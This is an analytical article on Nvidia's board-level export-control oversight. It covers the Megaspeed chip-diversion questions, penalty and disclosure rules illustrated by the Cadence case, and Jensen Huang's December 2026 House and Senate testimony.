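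The problem at Cadence would have been harder for directors to catch, because the people who knew the truth hid it from the compliance staff for five years. Directors could still have asked whether one officer was enough for a company selling chip design tools in China, and ordered a simple test of its records, such as comparing customers' email domains and delivery addresses with the Entity List. Nvidia could similarly check who asks for technical support. If engineers for the invented Kallang Compute always write from addresses at a company in Shenzhen, that suggests a link between the two companies, even if no salesperson mentions it.

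The transfer to Phytium in late 2020 is closer to the situation Nvidia's new reporting line is meant for. By then, Cadence's compliance staff had found the problem and senior executives knew about it. The plea agreement does not show whether anyone told the directors before the company moved the contracts. A head of trade compliance who could call a director might have stopped the transfer.

### What disclosure and late repairs are worth

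Both agencies reward companies that report their own violations. In a serious case, BIS's guidelines set the starting point for a penalty at up to the statutory maximum, or up to half of it if the company disclosed the violation voluntarily. Voluntary disclosure would have capped Applied's starting point at about $126 million. BIS normally gives this credit only if the report arrives before the government has learned the same facts elsewhere and begun investigating.

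The Justice Department can be more generous. Under the policy its national security lawyers applied to Cadence, a company that promptly reports its own violations, cooperates fully and fixes the problem can normally expect no prosecution and no fine, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Cadence could not have been certain of that result, because its sales to a military university might have counted as an aggravating circumstance.

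Cadence did not come forward voluntarily, although it had about five months to do so between closing the university's account in September 2020 and receiving a subpoena from BIS in February 2021. It spent part of that time moving the contracts to Phytium. The Justice Department gave it no credit for disclosure, but took 20%, or about $18 million, off a maximum fine of $90.6 million for its cooperation and corrective measures. The discount might have been larger if Cadence had collected more employees' messages and made more of its staff in China available for interviews without waiting for prosecutors to ask.

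A company can therefore still get credit for steps it takes after an inquiry begins, but not the credit for coming forward first. Cadence started hiring compliance staff in 2020, before the subpoena, but dismissed the account manager only in September 2024, ten months after a grand jury had also demanded records. Prosecutors did not say how much of the 20% was for early repairs rather than late ones. They decided that Cadence did not need an independent monitor, an outsider who checks a company's compliance and reports to the government, because of its repairs, the state of its compliance programme and its promise to file yearly reports.

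Nvidia probably can no longer get full disclosure credit over Megaspeed, because investigators asked for its sales records in May 2025. If Nvidia finds an unrelated customer whose chips have gone missing, it can still report that case first, and the oversight committee could require it to do so.

If investigators established that Nvidia had broken the law in its dealings with Megaspeed, the committee would count as a corrective step taken long after the inquiry began. Nvidia's decision in June 2025 to stop selling to Megaspeed should count for more, because it came seventeen months before the committee was created and directly limited the harm. Prosecutors would also look at how the compliance programme had worked at the time of the sales, before the committee existed.

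Even a large penalty discount would save Nvidia little relative to its size. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of Megaspeed's $4.6 billion in imports were illegal sales by Nvidia. The maximum BIS penalty would be $920 million, less than three days of Nvidia's operating income in fiscal 2026. A guilty plea, a monitor or a denial of export privileges would hurt the company far more. The committee could help Nvidia argue against those measures only if it could show prosecutors orders the company had refused and problems it had found and fixed.

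## The hearings and the charge that Nvidia acted too late

Prosecutors and critics both consider when a company fixed its compliance problems. In a Bloomberg Technology interview published on 4 December 2026, an industry compliance specialist said that Nvidia's new measures came too late and should have been in place a decade earlier. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's compliance changes came too late, interview guest says* summarised the interview without naming the specialist.

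In that summary, the complaint concerns the chief compliance officer Nvidia is hiring and the software that tracks its chips, not the oversight committee. Other critics haven't focused on the committee either. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld criticized the board for rehiring Huang, and John Busenbark criticized the compliance chief's reporting line. But the charge of acting too late also applies to the committee, because the board created it four years after the first US controls on AI chips and seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

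Nvidia did not need the committee a decade ago, though perhaps it needed the compliance chief. In 2016 it mostly sold graphics chips for video games, and the United States had no controls aimed at AI chips, so three directors meeting every quarter about national security would have had little to discuss. A compliance chief could still have been useful, because bribery law, competition law and the general export rules already applied to a large exporter. The 2015 restrictions on the Chinese military university that Cadence supplied were an early sign of trouble, but screening customers like that is a job for a compliance department.

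### What the board could have known, and when

A fairer test is when the directors had enough warning about Nvidia's own products. Leaving Megaspeed aside, these were some of the main public signs:

| Date | Event | Why it mattered to Nvidia's directors |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS first controlled advanced AI chips | The rules now limited where Nvidia could sell its best products |
| April 2023 | BIS fined Seagate $300 million over sales to Huawei | A technology company could misread the rules at great cost |
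| November 2023 | BIS required licences for Chinese-owned companies wherever they took delivery | Nvidia had to find out who owned its customers |
| December 2024 | A news report said Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia | Nvidia's own managers were worried about missing servers |
| February 2025 | Singapore began investigating false declarations about servers | The servers contained Nvidia's chips |
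| May 2025 | BIS published eleven warning signs for AI chip sales | The guidance applied directly to sellers like Nvidia |
| March 2026 | Prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro over about $510 million of servers | The servers contained restricted Nvidia chips |
| June 2026 | Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the chair of Nvidia's audit committee about diversion | The letter went to a director |
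| October 2026 | A shareholder sued the directors of Applied Materials over their oversight of export controls | Directors could face such suits themselves |

Until late 2024, the directors had only fairly general signs that selling chips abroad had become legally risky, as it had for the whole industry. They could reasonably have left that risk to managers and the nominating committee. The request for audits was more serious, because a company does not ask two large server makers to check whether their customers still have the equipment unless it suspects that some of it is missing. Two months later, police in Singapore were also asking whether customers still had the equipment.

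The subject therefore probably first warranted its own committee in early 2025, which would make the board about twenty months late. The list does look worse in hindsight than it would have then. The directors were also dealing with the AI Diffusion Rule, and they may have thought the nominating committee could handle diversion along with everything else.

That excuse is much weaker by June 2026. Directors could have read about the Super Micro case in the indictment, and Warren had raised the subject with one of them in her letter. They would not have noticed it in the sales figures, because the $510 million involved equals only about a quarter of one per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in fiscal 2026.

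Nvidia showed less concern in its public statements than in some of its actions. In October 2025, ten months after the report about the audits, its spokesperson said the company had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted Megaspeed's chips. Yet Huang, by his own account, knew of evidence of chip diversion by early 2026. *Jensen Huang testimony* (Bomey and Curi, 2026) describes a history of downplaying the problem. A director who compared the audits with the statements would have had good reason to ask what the managers really thought.

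### The invitation Huang declined in June

Huang could have answered the senators six months earlier. On 4 June 2026 he received a letter inviting him to a public hearing a week later (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). He would have had five minutes to present Nvidia's views on export controls and its business in China, followed by questions.

Huang declined to testify and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. Warren replied in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026) that Americans deserved answers "in a public forum". A week is short notice for the head of a company that size, but Nvidia could have proposed another date.

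The hearing went ahead on 11 June without him. One witness, a former senior director for technology at the National Security Council, spoke about the importance of export controls in the competition with China (Feith, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). The same day, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a statement by Warren that "massive numbers" of chips sold elsewhere had "somehow magically made it to China".

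If the board had announced the committee that week, it could have presented the committee as a response to Warren's letter and the Super Micro indictment. Instead, the board announced it five months later, five days after the chief executive resigned.

### Nearly twelve hours in the House

On 1 December, eight days after his reinstatement, Huang answered questions in a closed session with members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China. He said Nvidia had complied with all US export laws and had not knowingly diverted chips. When members asked about his dealings with Alice Huang, he repeatedly said he did not know or did not recall, according to the Associated Press report in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). In his opening statement, he denied ever giving her confidential information,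 as CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* reported.

The Foreign Affairs Committee publicised Huang's most surprising answers. Bomey and Curi report that, according to the committee, he testified that he was not aware that Chinese intelligence was interested in Nvidia's chips and was not familiar with the chips' defence uses. The committee chose which answers to publicise, and its chairman had openly criticised Huang, so a full transcript would be better evidence.

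If the account is accurate, Huang did not know the stated reason for the rules that govern his company's main product. BIS had described the military uses in its May 2025 guidance, which Nvidia's compliance staff must have read. Perhaps nobody briefed him, he forgot, or he was being careful under questioning. None of these explanations would reassure a director who relies on the chief executive to pass on warnings.

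Republican chairmen John Moolenaar and Brian Mast criticized Huang. Moolenaar said he had hoped for more openness and that Huang's credibility on national security had "taken a serious hit." Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness" to the risks. The phrase resembles language in the export rules, but Mast was giving a political opinion about Huang's attitude, and nobody has made such a legal finding about Nvidia.

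Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified in private the next day. Members said afterwards that he had contradicted parts of Huang's account, according to Bourg's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Grilled By Senators From Both Parties* (2026).

### What Huang told the Senate

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public for nearly four hours on 3 December. He told the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He said the problem lay further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers were not sending the chips to China (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*).

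Bourg noticed a change in Huang's prepared remarks about Megaspeed. On Tuesday Huang had denied, "to the best of my knowledge", that the company sent any chips to China. On Thursday he said only that he did not believe it was diverting chips there. He did not reverse himself, since the first denial was already hedged. But the second statement describes only his belief, so it would remain true even if inspectors later found half of Megaspeed's servers missing.

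Huang's main assurance about Nvidia has the same weakness. He told the senators he believed that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. A company that asks its customers few questions could sincerely say the same. The legal standard is stricter than belief, because a seller that is aware of a high probability of diversion can count as knowing about it.

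Huang also disclosed that Megaspeed had impeded Nvidia when it tried to inspect shipments, and that Teter had put it on the no-sell list as a result. So by June 2025 Nvidia knew that a customer buying billions of dollars of its chips was obstructing its checks. Four months later its spokesperson gave the press no hint of this. Megaspeed may have had an innocent reason, such as protecting its clients' secrets, and Nvidia did stop selling to it. But the directors needed to know about the obstruction, so Sonnenfeld and Tian's question about whether the board ever discussed Megaspeed now matters more.

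The chief executive also had a conflict of interest while his staff were dealing with Megaspeed. He testified that his relationship with Alice Huang lasted from late 2024 until about early 2026, so it continued for months after Teter's decision. Bomey and Curi add that he held a security clearance, which would have required him to report his relationship with Huang, a Chinese national. He said his lawyers had told him he did not have to disclose it to the government.

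Huang mentioned the oversight committee once in his prepared statement, after the two new executives and before the tracking software. He did not describe its powers or anything it had done. The committee was sixteen days old, so he may have had little to describe.

### How the senators responded

Senators of both parties were hostile, but they didn't all want the same thing. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked why Huang had supported selling some chips to China even though he accepted that Beijing was a threat. He replied that older American technology should be able to compete abroad if the government allowed it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable" and blamed his mistakes on arrogance. She was partly objecting to Trump administration policy, which allows some of those sales, and a compliance committee could not change that policy.

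Britt also asked how Nvidia kept its technology from companies affiliated with restricted customers. Huang said Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including affiliates it had learned about from recent news reports. This may be the day's most damaging answer for Nvidia's compliance programme. A ban on one company does little if its affiliates can still buy, and eighteen months after Nvidia barred Megaspeed, journalists were finding related companies that Nvidia's staff had missed.

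Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked Huang about the directors. Huang told him that he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the board and that the board had not directly asked about them until recently. Ricketts replied, "I don't believe a single word that you say," and called for subpoenas of the board's members. Scott and Warren said they would consider it. If the two senators agree, the three directors on Nvidia's oversight committee could have to testify about what they knew before joining it.

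Warren cared less about the affair and told the hearing that the main questions were how Huang had spent years raising profits by endangering national security "and why our government let him do that", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). She accused him of lying about chips reaching China as part of a "deliberate strategy", and asked whether he was "the only CEO in the world who doesn't read front-page stories" about his own business. When she pressed him to certify that he was not lying, he answered that his statement was truthful "in the context of your question".

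That answer was legalistic and did not help him, but it falls well short of proving Warren's charge. To show a deliberate strategy, she would need evidence that Huang knew particular chips were going to China when he denied it. The minutes and messages that might contain such evidence are not public. Scott demanded at the hearing that Nvidia preserve its records.

### "Until recently"

Huang said he had acted late because he had spent thirty years on engineering and growth and "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". He said he now better understood how China and others might obtain restricted technology.

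The first part is hard to accept, because Huang's dealings with political leaders show that he knew his chips mattered to governments. According to Fortune (2025), he met President Trump and Republicans from the same Senate committee on 3 December 2025, exactly a year before the hearing, while technology companies were seeking, among other things, permission for limited chip sales to China. That day he also spoke at CSIS, a Washington security think tank, which published the event as *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). Warren said in June 2026 that Huang had joined Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in China and met Xi about Nvidia's business.

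The second part is more believable. Somebody can be good at lobbying over trade policy and know almost nothing about how front companies work or how intelligence services approach their targets. Huang also testified that no official had warned him about Alice Huang. But the board had apparently seen the problem before he did, since it had decided in its fiscal 2026 self-evaluation to pay more attention to geopolitical risks.

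### The case for Nvidia

Nvidia had people working on export compliance long before the committee. In his prepared statement, Huang described a global team, within the company's legal and finance departments, that evaluates potential sales, checks customers and looks for red flags. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed shows that this work sometimes affected sales, even to a very large customer. Huang did not include the size of the team, the orders it had refused or how often managers had overruled it, which would have made a better defence.

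No one has established that Nvidia broke the law. According to Mollman and Feldman, a Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the Senate hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. After the hearing, Nvidia said Huang had "made clear" its compliance with export control laws. But the next day the company said its board was investigating whether his conduct had led to violations, so the directors do not seem to consider the matter closed.

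Warren asked whether law enforcement had questioned anyone at Nvidia about chip smuggling. Huang could not recall any federal official questioning him about it, and said that to his knowledge law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records. The Commerce Department did ask Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, so he was presumably speaking only for himself. Investigators can learn a lot from records without interviewing a chief executive, but the government's reassurance that there was "no evidence" would carry more weight if they had finished their inquiries.

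Huang's best argument was that one company can trace only so much. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about cloud companies that rent computing power to others, possibly including customers linked to China's military. "Obviously they're not my customers," Huang said of the end users, and he called finding out who they were "a real problem for the world". When Nvidia sells a chip to a server maker, which sells a server to a cloud company, which rents it to someone else, Nvidia has a contract only with the server maker.

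The specialist in the Bloomberg interview disagreed, saying companies can check customers and end users even when a supply chain is hard to trace. Nvidia's request for audits in 2024 supports this, since server makers need its chips and have good reason to cooperate. Huang is right that such checks will miss some smugglers, but they would still have caught a customer that could not produce its servers for inspection.

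Weak government enforcement is also part of the defence. The specialist said that enforcement in China and Southeast Asia had lacked resources under successive administrations, and that the Commerce Department needed more money and staff for unannounced checks on major customers. Helen Toner of Georgetown University had already told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that the chip controls had been "imperfectly applied and imperfectly enforced", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025). But she thought they were a huge success, or at least showed signs of becoming one.

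The Senate committee evidently agrees that the government bears some responsibility. After questioning Huang, it authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December. Nvidia has no power to search a warehouse in Malaysia, and a customer can refuse its inspectors, as Megaspeed apparently did. But BIS inspects very little, so a board worried about diversion could not have assumed that BIS would find it first, and had more reason to have Nvidia check for itself.

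### Could an earlier committee have prevented diversion?

Huang has said that some computers with Nvidia's chips have already reached China. The committee cannot bring them back, so in that sense it is too late. But critics also have to show that an earlier committee would have made a difference, which is less certain.

Senators put Megaspeed's purchases between March 2024 and June 2025 at nearly $12 billion. If those purchases were spread evenly over the fifteen months, about four fifths of them were complete by March 2025, soon after the warnings became specific. A committee created then could have caught only the remaining fifth. To catch the earlier purchases, the board would have needed a committee in 2023, when it had much less reason to create one.

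If the committee had existed earlier, it would probably have been more useful after the sales stopped than before. In June 2025, directors with direct access to the compliance team could have asked which other companies Megaspeed's owners controlled and whether any other customer was refusing inspections. They could also have asked Huang whether he had any personal connection with the company. He might have lied, but he told Ricketts that nobody had directly asked him until recently, and a question recorded in the minutes would have made concealment much riskier.

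A committee's effect on server makers is harder to judge. It might have demanded regular audits after 2024 instead of a single request, and regular audits make it more difficult for a dishonest buyer to show inspectors the same equipment twice. But managers could have demanded regular audits without a committee, and a passive committee might not have insisted on them.

### Trust in Washington

Scott said at the hearing that trust was the central issue, and asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". He meant government oversight. Nvidia created the committee, staffed it with existing directors and can abolish it, so the committee does not address his concern.

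The timing made this worse, because the board might have earned some credit by creating the committee in June, when it could have looked like a response to evidence. By December, Ricketts doubted everything Huang told him and wanted to question the directors too. Warren, who is expected to chair the Senate committee next year, called Nvidia's actions "an ongoing threat to the United States". EconoTimes also reported that the Republican Todd Young expected Congress to continue its scrutiny, with subpoenas if necessary.

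The White House trusted Huang regardless of the committee. Trump called Huang twice while Huang was out of the job, and Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the board, Mollman and Feldman report. During the Senate hearing, Trump wrote that the investigation should be "concise" and that Huang was vital to the AI race. Others in Washington will want proof from somebody other than Nvidia. The committee has probably changed few minds in either group so far, though a good record over several years could still matter to officials who decide on Nvidia's licences.

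### Is the committee still worth having?

Nvidia took in about $116 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November. At that rate, it will sell more in the next six months than in all of fiscal 2026. Most of the chips a smuggler might want over the next few years have not left the factory, so the committee is not too late for those chips.

Sellers also now have to do more under the rules than they did when Megaspeed was buying. Nvidia has to know about the tenants in some of its customers' data centres, and Huang conceded that not every customer or country would necessarily accept the software that verifies where Nvidia's chips are. Someone will have to decide whether to keep selling to those that refuse, and if that person is a chief executive with a sales target to meet, customers may face few consequences for refusing.

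The specialist said that Congress was set to include the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act in the annual defence bill. If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law and Congress starts reviewing chip licences, Nvidia's directors will have to explain doubtful customers to politicians as well as to BIS. Nora Johnson and her two colleagues will need to ask about those customers beforehand.
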